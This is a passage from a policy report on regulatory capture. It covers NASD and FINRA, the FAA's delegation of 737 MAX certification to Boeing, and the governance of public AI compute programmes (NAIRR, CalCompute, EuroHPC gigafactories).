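NASD also disciplined firms unevenly. The SEC counted the formal actions NASD brought under three market rules against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the industry's larger firms.

| Rule broken | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to trade at a quoted price | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
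| Quoting too wide a spread | 4 | 17 | 19 | 65 | 44 |
| Reporting trades late or wrongly | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 16 |

NASD brought more enforcement actions for refusing to trade and for bad reporting only after it learned that the SEC was worried about these problems. Its rule on wide spreads was of limited use, because it capped each dealer's spread at 125% of the average of the three narrowest, and those three could all be following the convention. Meanwhile, NASD had put substantial resources into pursuing small firms that used its automatic small-order system, a practice the big dealers disliked. Some of those firms may have broken the rules, but the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Comes Down Hard on Parent of Nasdaq* reported that the SEC's findings vindicated several small firms that had complained of harassment for trying to narrow spreads.

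NASD's structure made this outcome likely. Its by-laws guaranteed member firms a majority on the board, and dealers dominated the committee that drafted trading rules. Local committees of members also decided whether NASD's staff could bring disciplinary cases, and then judged those cases.

NASD accepted a censure in 1996 without admitting or denying the findings. It had already given people from outside the industry a majority on its board and moved regulation and the stock market into separate subsidiaries. It also agreed to end the committees' power to block cases and to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. From January 1997, new SEC rules required the public best price to include offers that dealers placed on systems such as Instinet, so dealers could no longer quote one price to each other and a worse one to everybody else. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb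 (2003) call this change the most significant of the new rules.

The evidence of capture is stronger here than for the TVA or PJM. The law required NASD's rules to protect investors and the public interest, which meets the first test. For the second, the dealers' own prices on Instinet supply a baseline, and NASD left the practice unchallenged for at least four years after learning of it. The best evidence on the third test is that NASD had a commercial reason to want narrower spreads, because the New York Stock Exchange was using Nasdaq's wide spreads to persuade companies to move their shares. NASD's failure to act went against that interest and is hard to explain without the influence of the dealers on its committees.

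The main objection is to the word "shift", because dealers had run NASD since 1939 and it may never have put investors first. The SEC also shares the blame. A 1963 study by its own staff described dealers who failed to honour quotes and "held hands" with one another, three decades before the SEC opened a formal inquiry. The SEC was a competent supervisor with full legal powers over NASD, but it took a study by two academics, press reports and lawsuits to prompt it to act.

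### The dispute over FINRA

In 2005 the SEC published a second report that found failures in NASD's oversight of Nasdaq. NASD gave up ownership of the market, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA now oversees more than 3,000 firms and more than 600,000 brokers. It does not own a stock exchange, so it does not have the conflict of interest that did the most damage in the 1990s.

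Critics still say that FINRA leans toward the industry. One early example is its handling of the fraud run by Allen Stanford, who sold investors about $7 billion of bogus certificates of deposit. A committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that staff had received several credible warnings between 2003 and 2005 but had not followed them up properly, partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities under their jurisdiction. That explanation suggests that staff were too cautious about their legal powers, more than that they wanted to protect Stanford's firm.

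*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, provides broader evidence from the disciplinary records that FINRA publishes. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Around half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of that group found work in the industry again within a year. This shows that the industry tolerates a good deal of misconduct, but not that FINRA is captured. A government regulator might have done no better, and the study has no comparable set of advisers under one. FINRA also deserves some credit for publishing the records, which a body trying to hide its members' behaviour would not have done.

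The opposite complaint is that FINRA has too much power for a private body. It can fine a firm or expel it, and expulsion usually ends the firm's business. Alpine Securities, a small brokerage, argued that the Constitution does not allow a private organisation to do this without government control. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine before the SEC could review the decision. The court did not stop FINRA's case against the firm, and in 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the dispute. The argument continued in 2026, with a House hearing in March and a review of FINRA's enforcement in June.

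By Peltzman's reasoning, complaints from firms are weak evidence about whether a regulator serves them. A regulator can also be both oppressive and lax. In the 1990s NASD was lenient toward its large dealers and pursued small firms that annoyed them, so a small firm could fairly have called it oppressive while an investor called it lax. The best test of whether FINRA does the same would be to compare its penalties for similar violations by large and small firms, allowing for the number of customers affected. FINRA's board has more public governors than industry ones, which makes a repeat of the 1990s less likely but doesn't establish whether FINRA favors large firms.

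### Boeing's checks on its own aircraft

Aviation differs because a government agency, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), must approve each aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Congress has long allowed the FAA to delegate some of this work. Under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, a unit of Boeing employees checks designs and tests on the agency's behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 people and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45.

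The FAA at first left 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had handed over 79 of 91, according to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. During testing, Boeing increased how far the software could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they had not. False sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

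The Democratic majority on the House Transportation Committee published its findings in September 2020 after an 18-month inquiry. It found that in some cases, Boeing employees working for the FAA knew of problems and did not tell the agency. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Some employees in the unit later learned of this, but the FAA did not. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the unit's members who replied said they had perceived undue pressure. The inquiry also found that FAA managers overruled the agency's specialists after Boeing objected to their advice, including on how to protect the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris.

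In January 2020, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary judged the delegation system sound and recommended improving it. It pointed out that the FAA could not hire enough specialists to check every part of every aircraft. That is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why the agency delegated so much of the MAX review or why important facts didn't reach the engineers who needed them.

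The first test is easy here, because the law tells the FAA to put safety first. The other two depend on which decision is at issue. The FAA approved MCAS partly because Boeing misled it. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that set pilot training, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A deceived regulator is not necessarily a captured one. The FAA managers' decisions to overrule specialists are better evidence of capture, because the managers had the facts and sided with the company.

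The growth of delegation is the hardest to classify, because Boeing and other manufacturers lobbied for it and Congress repeatedly agreed. Congress pressed the FAA to delegate more in a law enacted in October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash. Part of the shift took place in the agency's instructions, as it did with the Interstate Commerce Commission and trucking. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that the FAA's oversight of Boeing was partly captured, but it does not show that capture caused the crashes. A fully independent FAA with the same incomplete documents could also have approved the dangerous design.

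Congress kept delegation but changed its rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual members of a manufacturer's unit and assign its own safety staff to advise them. A company may not interfere with their work. The FAA must also check the assumptions behind safety-critical features, including how fast pilots will react, before it delegates their approval.

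The new law did not immediately fix Boeing's problems. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. A month later, an expert panel required by the 2020 law reported that some employees in Boeing's unit still feared retaliation. In 2019 the FAA had taken back the final safety sign-off for each new MAX, and it let Boeing resume part of that work only in September 2025.

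### The case for self-regulation

Supporters of self-regulation say that an industry knows more about its own products than a government does, can write rules faster and can pay for good staff. They also expect rival firms to want each other checked. Even in its 1996 report, the SEC agreed that self-regulation could offer expertise, quick responses, savings for the taxpayer and ethical standards above the legal minimum, provided that the association investigated its members vigorously.

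The argument for relying on industry expertise holds up well, since James understood the boiler rule as well as anyone and Boeing's engineers knew things about MCAS that the FAA did not. But in both cases the people who knew the most also had the strongest reason to withhold or misuse what they knew. A body can reduce the problem by asking experts with a conflict of interest for evidence and letting someone else decide, which is roughly what ASME's five-person review did.

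The record on speed is more mixed. ASME took 17 days to answer a question it should have refused and 11 weeks to answer Hydrolevel's complaint. The first reply was quick because nobody checked it. NASD had the information in 1990 and the power to act on it, but was slow because acting would have cost its leading members money. Self-regulators seem likely to be quick where members agree that they need a rule, for instance on a common technical format, and slow where the rule would reduce members' profits.

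Money is probably the strongest practical argument for self-regulation. NASD promised $100 million for better enforcement without waiting for Congress to fund it, and FINRA doesn't have to follow government pay scales. The FAA, by contrast, had about one employee for every 33 people in Boeing's unit. But money helps only if staff are free to use what they find. Some NASD staff understood the pricing convention in 1992, but their superiors ignored the memorandum.

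The three cases most clearly limit the argument that rivals will police each other. Rivals watch each other when one gains at another's expense, which is why Hydrolevel challenged a letter through ASME and then the courts. They have much less reason to object when they all profit from the same weak rule. Nasdaq dealers punished the few who did not go along, and the customers who were harmed had no seat on the committee. Rivalry did little in the Boeing case either, because Airbus could not see Boeing's test results or its correspondence with the FAA.

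Some writers now want a body like FINRA for frontier AI developers. A developer would probably report a competitor that faked a safety test, if it could find out. It would have less reason to complain that the test was too easy, since it has to pass the same one.

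## Do American programmes for shared AI compute serve researchers or suppliers?

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main American programme for sharing AI compute with university researchers. Companies have no vote in it, but they supply some of its resources. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, has run NAIRR as a pilot since January 2024. Researchers and teachers can apply for free supercomputer time, cloud computing credit, or access to data and AI models.

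### The original plan

Congress asked for a plan in a law that took effect in January 2021. A task force of 12 people, drawn equally from government, universities and private organisations, started work that June. Its members included Andrew Moore, who ran Google's cloud AI business, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had campaigned for a national research cloud. It also included Dan Stanzione, who directs the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and Michael Norman, a former director of the San Diego Supercomputer Center. A coalition of civil rights and technology groups complained that the task force had no civil rights representative.

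The task force's final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), recommended $2.6 billion in funding over six years, including $2.25 billion for computing, data and other resources. It also proposed a governance structure with five parts.

| Body | Who would sit on it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Steering committee | Senior officials from federal agencies | Set the direction and choose the suppliers |
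| Programme office | 8 to 10 federal staff, based at NSF | Oversee the operator |
| Operator | A non-government organisation or consortium | Run the service and set the rules for sharing out time |
| User committee and three advisory boards | 6 to 8 people each, chosen by the operator | Advise the operator |
| Evaluator | An independent outside organisation | Measure results |

Federal officials would have kept the choice of whose machines to use, the decision that matters most to suppliers. The advisory bodies would have been a weaker safeguard. The operator, with input from federal officials, would have picked its own advisers, including the users who were supposed to report its faults. The task force wanted the technology board to represent industry and government "with some academic involvement", so suppliers could have advised on which equipment to offer. The task force asked only for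 care over board members' conflicts of interest.

Congress never provided the $2.6 billion.

### What exists in late 2026

NSF built the pilot from existing programmes and donations, with help from 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). The pilot had reached about 400 research teams and educators after 18 months. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the figure at about 900 after two and a half years, in all 50 states.

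Congress has still not passed a law establishing NAIRR. Members of the House reintroduced a bill to do so in March 2025, and senators did the same in 2026, but MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reported in September that the pilot still lacked permanent status. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), and NSF is now making it a lasting part of its research infrastructure.

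The main step so far came on 1 September 2026, when NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up an operations centre with the Texas centre. That is $7 million a year, about 12% of what the task force thought an operator would need. The operations centre will run the website, train users and coordinate the organisations that provide computing. Under NSF's rules, it may not use the money to buy research hardware or hold competitions for new suppliers.

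NSF has also announced $100 million for up to ten regional AI hubs. Community College Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026) reports that each hub would receive $4 million to $12 million over five years. The money covers coordination and training, while universities, states, charities and companies are to provide the computing. The hubs could therefore depend on donated or discounted equipment even more than the pilot does.

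### What the companies give

The private partners contribute in kind, with cloud credits, software, AI models and staff time. At the launch, Nvidia promised $30 million over two years, including $24 million of computing on its own cloud service, and Microsoft promised $20 million of cloud credits. NSF did not state the contributions' total value or their share of the pilot in its call for an operator or its announcement of the winner.

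A rough estimate is possible for the early months. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calculated that the pilot's projects had the use of about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations on publicly funded machines. At full speed those machines could do about 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the pilot's share came to

3.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3.77 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 849,000 seconds

or about ten days of their time. CSET treats the machines as equal to about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which makes the allocation worth about 1.2 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is about $3.5 million. The $44 million of computing that Nvidia and Microsoft promised would then be more than 90% of the total.

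That figure probably overstates the private share by a wide margin. It compares the public machines' first months with a promise that, in Nvidia's case, covered two years, and it relies on the companies' own prices. Researchers also may not have used all the credits. Counted by project instead of by dollar, the private share is much smaller: none of the first 35 projects, which NSF and the Energy Department announced in May 2024, depended on a company's cloud for its main allocation. According to NCSA, the University of Illinois's supercomputing centre, 27 of them got time on NSF-funded machines and the other eight on Energy Department systems.

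Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, received credits from the pilot to use commercial AI models. In Interconnects' *Saving the National AI Research Resource & my AI policy outlook*, written after the 2024 election, he called the credits "nowhere near a major amount of compute" but thought the programme was working.

The companies also have some say in who uses the resources they donate. NSF's call for an operator refers to partners' technical representatives who are "directly involved in the allocation and utilization" of their own resources. This is partly practical, since somebody has to open the accounts, but it could let a company turn down a project that tests its models for dangerous behaviour. Outsiders would have no way to know. A public log of the requests each partner declined, with reasons, would show whether this happens.

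### Would it subsidise the cloud companies?

The best-known objection to NAIRR predates its pilot. In October 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that study technology and power, urged the task force to reconsider the whole idea. They argued that only the largest technology companies could provide enough computing in the short or medium term, so the government would have to rent from them, and a programme meant to spread power over AI would "expand and entrench" those companies' power.

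The institutes also argued that because the companies supply software and working environments as well as chips, they influence how researchers work and which questions seem worth asking. The institutes added that a government that depends on these companies for its national research programme would find it harder to regulate them. In FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*, AI Now's co-founder Meredith Whittaker said the plan amounted to "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech". The institutes wanted the money spent instead on fellowships, neglected fields of research and audits of companies' AI systems.

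Supporters of renting had already argued that commercial clouds were cheaper to set up and easier to keep up to date. In 2020 a national commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, wanted to avoid the high start-up costs of a government data centre. In January 2021 John Etchemendy of Stanford said that a government supercomputer centre would be "obsolete within a few years". The institutes quoted both in their objection, and pointed out that executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle sat on the commission. Their membership is a good reason to check the commission's argument about costs, but it doesn't make that argument wrong.

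The pilot's first projects ran on machines at universities and national laboratories, which counts against the forecast that the government would have to rent. Etchemendy was partly right about obsolescence, because Summit, one of the largest of those machines, shut down in November 2024 after about six years. The task force had planned for this, assuming a six-year life and a new $750 million purchase every two years. Public ownership was therefore feasible, but only with regular funding that Congress has not provided.

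The subsidy claim also fits the pilot poorly, because most of the known contributions have gone from companies to researchers. Some public money does go to the companies. NSF gave a San Diego-led project called CloudBank $20 million to connect researchers with Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia clouds and to handle the companies' contributions to the pilot, according to Biz New Orleans' *National Science Foundation Expands Access to the Cloud*. But public purchases don't always favour the biggest firms. SambaNova (2026), a much smaller rival to Nvidia, reports that $3.5 million of a $5 million NSF award to the Texas centre will buy its hardware for a service open to NAIRR users.

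The argument about entrenchment is harder to dismiss. Free credits are also a way to win customers. NAIRR projects typically last 12 months, and a laboratory that spends that year adapting its software to one company's cloud must then pay that company or do the work again. Even the publicly owned machines mostly run on Nvidia chips. NSF could measure the effect by asking former users, a year after their credits ended, whether they were paying the same company. If few were, that would suggest the credits served more as donations than as marketing.

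The institutes' alternative has a similar weakness, because research without public compute isn't independent either. Gil and Jha (2024), in *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources*, found that many AI professors work in industry for a day a week or more, with access to large computers and private data, but often cannot publish the results. Fellowships and audits would help people who study AI through law, history or fieldwork, but would do little for someone who needs a thousand chips for a month.

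### Who gets the time?

The pilot's website lists each award with the project's leader and a summary, but NSF does not announce how many applicants were rejected or where they worked. Without that information, a low share of awards for small colleges could mean that reviewers turned them down or that few of them applied.

The second explanation has some support. Gil and Jha's workshop found that many AI researchers didn't know about national computing resources or felt uncomfortable competing for them, and that universities with only one or two AI professors often lacked the necessary experience and coaching. NSF has since made applying easier. In 2024 a decision could take three months because of the volume of requests. By September 2025 a small start-up request needed only a short description and got an answer within two weeks, according to Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources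 via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025). A full-scale request needs three pages. By Olson's reasoning, this should help small users most, because the effort of applying is larger relative to what they stand to gain.

The operations centre must keep performance figures. It could also publish requests and refusals by type of institution, the hours each project received and the machine it used. The pilot's request system already contains all of this.

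### The centres that run it

The San Diego and Texas centres are non-profit university organisations, so they don't profit from NAIRR as a cloud company might. But they employ many people on federal grants, and they appear together across NSF's computing programmes.

| NSF programme | San Diego | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations centre, $35 million | Leads | Collaborates and supplies the website's software |
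| CloudBank 2.0, $20 million | Leads | |
| National Data Platform, one of two main awards in an $83 million programme | Leads | Partner |
| Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a national supercomputing project | Partner | Leads |
| Sagebrush AI service, $5 million | | Runs it |

Both centres also run machines that the pilot has offered to researchers, including San Diego's Voyager and the Texas centre's Frontera and Lonestar6. Two people with close ties to the centres sat on the task force that proposed an operator.

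An innocent explanation for all of this is that few organisations in the country have run computing services for thousands of outside scientists, so the same ones would probably keep winning fair competitions. NSF advertised the operator's job openly. The two task force members were a minority of the 12, and the task force finished its work more than three years before the award. The early allocations don't suggest favouritism either, since most of the 27 projects on NSF machines went to Delta, the Illinois computer.

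The competition's rules did narrow the field, however. NSF wanted the leaders to come from one organisation, with at most one other institution to fill a gap in skills, and said it would count heavy use of outside partners against a proposal. These rules make management clearer, but they ruled out a broad alliance of small colleges. The Tennessee Valley Authority's reliance on the farm colleges began in much the same way, with a sensible preference for institutions that could already do the work.

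A direct conflict of interest may arise in 2027. Within a year of the award, the operations centre must present a plan either to take over the pilot's allocation and user support work or to leave it with the teams that do it now. If it takes over, people at San Diego and Texas would help decide which researchers get time, and sometimes on which machines, while their own centres benefit from showing that their computers are in demand.

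The bias need not be deliberate. Gil and Jha's workshop reported that supercomputing centres tend to judge AI by usage, so they focus on a few enormous jobs, whereas most academic AI research consists of many small projects by students. A centre could sincerely believe it was serving science while its rules suited large users best. James Kwak's idea of cultural capture fits this better than Stigler's theory does.

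If reviewers steered researchers to the two centres, the usage records would show it. For example, if the centres provided 30% of the pilot's capacity in both 2026 and 2029, but their share of its hours rose from 30% to 45%, somebody should check whether researchers had requested those machines or reviewers had steered them there. NSF could avoid the problem by having reviewers with no link to any provider assign the time.

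The centres are a second narrow interest because they have much at stake and are easy to organise. They have not yet had the power over allocation they would need to act on that interest.

### Elected users

The 2024 workshop called for researchers to have much more power. Gil and Jha's first recommendation was a standing governance structure centred on elected representatives of the AI research community. They would propose how to set priorities for computing time and report on how well providers responded to users. They would also judge whether commercial services were worth having when companies guaranteed neither price nor reliability.

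NSF adopted part of this idea. The operations centre must convene a User Forum that is independent of the centre and whose members elect their own chair and board. This improves on the task force's plan, in which the operator would have chosen the user committee. But the centre designs the forum's first rules, and the forum can only share good practice and give feedback. It has no vote on allocation or on the choice of suppliers. The private partners organise their own forum, which NSF attends.

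Elections would also not guarantee that small users are represented. Researchers at large universities know more of the voters and have more time for committees, so they might win most of the seats. Reserving some seats for colleges without doctoral programmes would reduce that risk.

### Has anyone captured NAIRR?

The first test is NAIRR's stated purpose, which has changed. When the pilot started, its goals included increasing the diversity of talent and improving capacity. By September 2025, NSF had replaced the first with expanding the AI workforce and the second with increasing the "use of world-class public and private-sector AI resources". A new administration hostile to diversity programmes is enough to explain the first change. The second is more relevant to capture, because a programme meant partly to increase the use of private resources can hardly depart from its purpose by using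 more of them. As with the Interstate Commerce Commission, the purpose may change before the decisions do. No public record shows that suppliers asked for the new wording.

For the second test, the first 35 awards, which favoured public machines, provide a baseline. Detecting a shift would need the same breakdown for the roughly 900 teams that have followed. Without that breakdown, there is no established shift to explain under the third test. The evidence so far doesn't show that either the companies or the academic centres have captured NAIRR, and because the sums are small, any loss has probably been small too. More funding would make NAIRR more useful to researchers, but it would also increase the incentive to capture it.

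### CalCompute

California has tried to avoid dependence on the cloud companies by writing public ownership into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), better known for its safety rules for frontier developers, also calls for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, with a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", within the University of California if possible. This meets the main objection of AI Now and Data & Society, although the state would still have to buy the chips.

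The law doesn't create the cluster itself. It creates a consortium of 14 unpaid members to design it.

| Seats | Group | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | University of California, other research institutions and national laboratories | Secretary of Government Operations |
| 4 | Experts in technology and AI | Secretary of Government Operations |
| 3 | Labour organisations | Speaker of the Assembly |
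| 3 | Ethicists, consumer advocates and other public-interest groups | Senate Rules Committee |

The governor appoints the secretary, who fills eight of the 14 seats, a majority. No seats are reserved for cloud companies or chip makers, but the section that creates the consortium does not bar their employees from the four expert seats. Start-ups and small businesses, which might want to use the cluster, have no reserved seats either.

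The consortium must recommend how to govern CalCompute and choose its users, and estimate what it would cost. It must also describe any proposed contract or partnership with a company. The Government Operations Agency must submit the consortium's report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and the consortium then dissolves.

None of this takes effect until the legislature provides money. According to the UC CalCompute Coalition, a group that campaigns for the project, the legislature had not done so by May 2026 and nobody had appointed the consortium. In August, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in California's register of required reports, listed the deadline but no filing. A consortium appointed after that would have had less than five months to write a report with seven required parts.

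Outside groups are trying to fill the gap. The coalition is nominating candidates for all four groups of seats, and a project seeking donations on the funding site Manifund plans to write the report and deliver it to the agency. Both are advocates of public computing, not suppliers. But writing the first draft would give them an advantage, and a company could take the same opportunity.

CalCompute has made no decisions, so the second and third tests do not apply yet. Suppliers could benefit from the delay, because California's public universities continue to buy from them. Cal State's contracts with OpenAI run until 2029 and cost roughly $56 million, and the University of California announced another OpenAI deal in November 2026 before it had settled the purchase terms, according to CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). Calling the delay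 capture would require evidence that suppliers had worked to block the funding, because a legislature with other priorities could also have caused it.

Some universities have not waited for the state. UC San Diego built its own chatbot, TritonGPT, and has licensed or shared parts of the technology with other campuses. The community colleges want $21 million for a similar system, which they say would cost a fraction of the commercial price. These systems run existing open models, which is far less demanding than training new ones, so they don't settle the argument about cost.

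If the University of California hosts CalCompute, the law lets it accept private donations for the project. The university could then take gifts from the AI companies it was paying with public money, and the law sets no limit on a donation's size or on the conditions a donor may attach. Donating is probably the easiest way for suppliers to gain influence over CalCompute, since they cannot simply rent the state a platform.

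## Who decides who gets Europe's public AI computing capacity?

European law keeps suppliers off the board that spends public computing money, but lets them join the consortia that will receive much of it. The board is part of the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body that pools European and national funds to buy supercomputers and share out time on them. EuroHPC was set up in 2018 and took its present form under a 2021 regulation. A January 2026 regulation gave it the job of supporting "AI gigafactories", very large computing sites that private consortia will build and run.

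### Votes on the board

The board consists of the European Commission, which represents the EU, and 39 participating states, according to EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board*. Twelve of those states, including the United Kingdom, Canada and Türkiye, are outside the EU. Under the statutes on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the Commission holds half the votes and must cast them as a block. How the states share the other half depends on the decision.

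| Decision | How the states' half is divided | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|
| General matters, such as the director, the administrative budget and access rules for supercomputers | Equally, about 1.3% of all votes each | The Commission and at least 20 of the 39 states |
| Choosing gigafactory consortia and setting the terms of the EU's access to them | Among the 27 EU states only, by number and population | The Commission and at least 15 states with 65% of the EU's population |
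| Buying a particular supercomputer, or matters concerning one gigafactory's public oversight body | In proportion to the money each state has committed to it | 75% of all votes |

Suppose Germany and France oppose a ranking of gigafactory bids, while the Commission and the other 25 EU states support it. The 25 have about 66% of the EU's population, so the ranking passes. If Austria, with about 2%, joins the opponents, support falls to about 64% and the ranking fails, although 24 of 27 governments back it.

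A state's financial contribution matters more once a site exists. The gigafactory tender gives an example in which one state commits €120 million to a site and another commits €80 million. On matters concerning the site's oversight body, the Commission would have 50% of the votes, the first state 30% and the second 20%. The Commission and the first state could pass a decision with their combined 80%, but the Commission and the second state could not pass one with 70%. The first state would therefore have a veto, while the second would not.

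No decision passes without the Commission's support. A company could therefore block a decision by persuading the Commission alone, whereas at PJM it would have to persuade two of the five sectors. To get a gigafactory selected, it would need the support of the Commission and at least 15 governments.

### What the industry associations do

The founding members also include two industry associations, ETP4HPC for supercomputing and DAIRO for data, AI and robotics. EuroHPC calls them private members. Their chairs may attend board meetings and speak, but cannot vote.

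The private members have more influence over research funding. They draft the research agenda, then send it to an advisory group of up to 12 people, six of whom they may appoint. The agenda feeds into the multi-year programme from which EuroHPC's director prepares each year's plan. AI policy experts worried most about this kind of agenda-setting power, although the board must still approve the result. The board itself appoints all 12 advisers on machine purchases.

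The associations have contributed far less in return for this role than they promised. The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, found that they had contributed €18.4 million in kind, less than 5% of the promised €420 million, according to Science|Business' *joint undertakings have mixed success securing private resources*. The target for 2021 to 2027 is higher, at €900 million. The shortfall weakens the argument that industry should have a say because it shares the cost, though it does not show that the associations bent the research programme to suit their members.

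The European Court of Auditors has raised no concern about capture. In October 2025 it approved the 2024 accounts and payments of EuroHPC and the other joint undertakings but warned of one major area of risk, according to ERA Portal Austria's *ECA report gives green light to Joint Undertakings* (2025). Such an audit checks whether officials spent and recorded money properly, so it would not reveal a lawful grant programme that consistently favoured the same companies.

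### Who gets time today

The EU's share of computing time on the supercomputers EuroHPC already owns is based on its share of the cost, up to half on the largest machines and 35% on mid-range ones. The host countries control the rest. Public-sector researchers and small firms working on their own innovations can use the EU's share for free. Commercial users pay market prices and may use no more than 20% of the EU's time.

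Independent experts on an Access Resource Committee rank the proposals. Their areas include AI, chemistry, engineering, industry and the public sector, but both seats for the social sciences and humanities were vacant in September 2026. A separate user group gives EuroHPC feedback. Its ten members all come from universities, research institutes or a national weather service, so none is from a start-up.

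EuroHPC must report how much computing time each participating state used, and the board must monitor use by country and type of user. These duties would help an outsider detect a shift in allocation. An interim evaluation quoted by the Council of the EU found EuroHPC "particularly effective" at building supercomputers and giving researchers, industry and the public sector access to them. That is some evidence that the older programme serves its purpose, but it could give many users access and still favour some of them.

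### The rules for gigafactories

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) created a different arrangement for gigafactories, because each is expected to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. A consortium of companies, which may include public bodies and chip or cloud suppliers, builds and operates the site. The consortium must be established in the EU, and its lead member must be headquartered there and under European control. Companies from outside the participating states may join, with restrictions if their presence would threaten the EU's security or strategic interests.

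The EU can pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating states must at least match its contribution. The consortium pays for everything else, including electricity and staff. The public side can either buy part of the equipment or commit in advance to buying computing time of the same value. In the tender, EuroHPC chose to buy computing time.

Whether public money buys equipment or computing time affects how much computing time the public gets. Suppose a site's equipment costs €1.2 billion, and the EU and the host state each commit €200 million. If they bought a third of the equipment, they would get a third of the computing time. But the price of computing time also has to cover buildings, power, staff and profit. If five years of the site's whole output would sell for €2.4 billion, the same €400 million would buy only a sixth of it.

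The rights that the regulation guarantees to researchers and small firms cover an even smaller part, about 8% of the site's time in the example. Public bodies, small and fast-growing firms doing their own innovation, and companies with EU-funded research projects can use the EU's share free of charge. The EU may also hold competitions to give free time to projects that build open frontier models. The host state negotiates the terms of its own share, and may add some of that time to the EU's pool.

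The regulation requires the board to act if the EU's computing time is divided very unevenly between types of user. It also reserves capacity for EU-funded research and gives that research scheduling priority. For exceptionally large jobs, however, such as training a big model, the tender requires operators only to make their best efforts to provide one undivided block of machines. A research team that needs the whole site for a month may therefore depend on the goodwill of the site's commercial customers.

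### The tender and its delays

EuroHPC JU is seeking seven consortia in two groups through its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). It measures size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
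| EU money for the first phase, each | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible EU money for expansion, each | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

States must at least match each EU contribution. The EU has committed €1 billion in total, and the other €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget. Sites must open within 18 months of contract signing, and public payments then run for five years.

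Bidders must state their prices for computing services in advance, and EuroHPC scores their bids on value for money. When a site expands, the public price per unit of computing performance may not rise above the original one. This cap protects taxpayers from an increase but does not guarantee them a share of falling costs. If the cost of a unit of performance fell by 25% a year, it would be about 42% of its original level after three years, and an operator still charging the maximum price would keep the savings.

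The selection of AI gigafactories is still at an early stage. In an earlier call for interest, the Commission hoped for four or five participants and received 77 proposals covering 60 locations, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Three weeks before the original deadline of 12 November 2026, nobody had submitted a formal bid, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). That alone means little, because bidders often wait until the last days. EuroHPC moved the deadline for large sites to 3 December and then to 30 December, and the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027. The Commission still expects to choose winners early in 2027, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

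Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said governments had asked for more time to arrange money and contracts. Three bidders doubted the business model because few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*.

### Partners who sell to the site and buy from it

A gigafactory's owners can also be its suppliers and customers, as at the South Korean centre. České Radiokomunikace, a Czech communications company preparing a bid, has brought in the computer maker Bull to provide servers and software, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*. České Radiokomunikace has also signed agreements with the AI company Multiverse Computing and the German firm Polarise, which together want tens of megawatts of the site's capacity. Multiverse is a member of the Spanish consortium,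 so it could be a part-owner of one site and a large customer of another.

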